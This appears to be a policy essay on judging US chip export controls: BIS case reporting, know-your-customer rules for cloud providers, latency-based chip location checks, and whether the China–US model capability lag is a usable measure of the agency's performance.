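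Case counts still belong at the start of this sequence because Congress needs them to judge whether agents have enough work or too much. Researchers also need the details of each case to estimate smuggling. Each case would be far more informative if BIS reported how many H100e it involved, how many of them agents stopped before they reached China, and how long the investigation took. Readers could then distinguish a year in which ten cases involved 30,000 H100e and agents stopped 25,000 of them from a year in which ten cases involved only chips that had reached China two years before the charges. An agency could also reasonably try to increase the number stopped.

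### Collecting the data

The November rule will produce two new sources of information, both with gaps. Licence applications should identify Chinese customers and how much computing power they want, and sellers must report exempt sales to American companies in the five listed countries. But a Chinese developer could rent 7,000 H100s in Europe, 700 from each of ten unconnected providers, without any provider reaching the threshold of about 760, and it could rent more in Virginia. The sellers' reports will show who bought the chips, but someone else may be using them.

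Know-your-customer rules would fill much of this gap. In the ChinaTalk article, Zakaria wanted Commerce to adopt the rules it had proposed in January 2024. Each provider would identify its customers' ultimate owners and report how many chip-hours each large customer used. A government office could then add up the ten rentals of 700. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing power they provide to customers covered by the rule separate from the rest, which would make the counting easier.

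However, a provider can find its Chinese customers only by identifying all its customers, including American start-ups and foreign hospitals that would rather not tell the US government what they rent. A high threshold would exempt most of them. Providers also wouldn't need to report what customers run, since the indicator requires only an owner, a location and a number of chip-hours. Zakaria thought lawyers and policymakers should design such limits.

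If investigators can use the reports to bring cases, customers have a reason to hide behind shell companies, as Alibaba did even when renting was legal, and this makes the estimate less accurate. Statistical agencies deal with this problem by promising not to pass individual answers to the police. Such a promise would probably produce more accurate figures, but Congress might find it hard to accept that one office knew about an illegal rental and couldn't tell BIS. As a compromise, providers could report totals to a statistical office while BIS relied on licence applications and its own investigations.

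Location checks would improve the estimate of smuggling. A server in a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, it can be at most 500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip look further away than it is, but a distant chip can look closer only if someone has stolen its key.

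A location check confirms that a chip is in Johor but doesn't show who is renting it. It could replace many visits by inspectors, who might count dummy servers as real. The main drawback is that foreign buyers may suspect that a chip able to report its location can also report other things or be shut down remotely, and some might choose Chinese chips instead. Suppliers would have to add the software to chips already in use. Owners with something to hide would refuse it, so a high refusal rate would be worth publishing.

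All these measures raise costs for data centres in Malaysia and Singapore that have done nothing wrong. A bank that wants a hundred chips for its own use may go to whichever provider asks the fewest questions. Common rules among host countries would limit this, but the host governments would then want a say in how Washington used the data.

### Whether capability is too slow and noisy to judge an agency

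A manager at BIS could fairly object to being held responsible for the lag, because the agency doesn't control Chinese research, American progress or Beijing's import policy. Even with little displacement, the November rule might delay Chinese developers by just under two months. The lag has varied between four and 14 months since 2023, and a single model's score is uncertain by about three index points either way, equivalent to two and a half months at 14 points a year, so nobody could detect a two-month effect from the results of one or two models.

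The objection is valid for annual targets for the lag. The lag could shorten even if a rule worked perfectly, and an agency could meet its target without doing anything if Moonshot had a bad year.

It is less convincing about speed. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model came out, while prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer about two years after the last alleged shipments. The main delay is the time it takes to develop models with the chips, and prices and supply estimates can serve as indicators during that period. Annual penalty totals are also noisy, since one large settlement can double them.

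It makes more sense to hold BIS responsible for the stages it can influence. Before the February deadline, it could forecast how much rented computing power Chinese companies will lose by the end of 2027 and how much they will replace. An independent office would then publish the estimates with their ranges. If BIS missed the forecast, it would have to explain the result, although the miss alone wouldn't prove that it had done badly. No one can demand that explanation when the only target is a number of inspections.

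The lag is better suited to judging the policy over several years, which is a job for Congress and the White House. If supply fell for three years as BIS had forecast, but the lag kept shrinking, BIS would have done its work, and Congress would have to decide whether restricting chips was still worthwhile.
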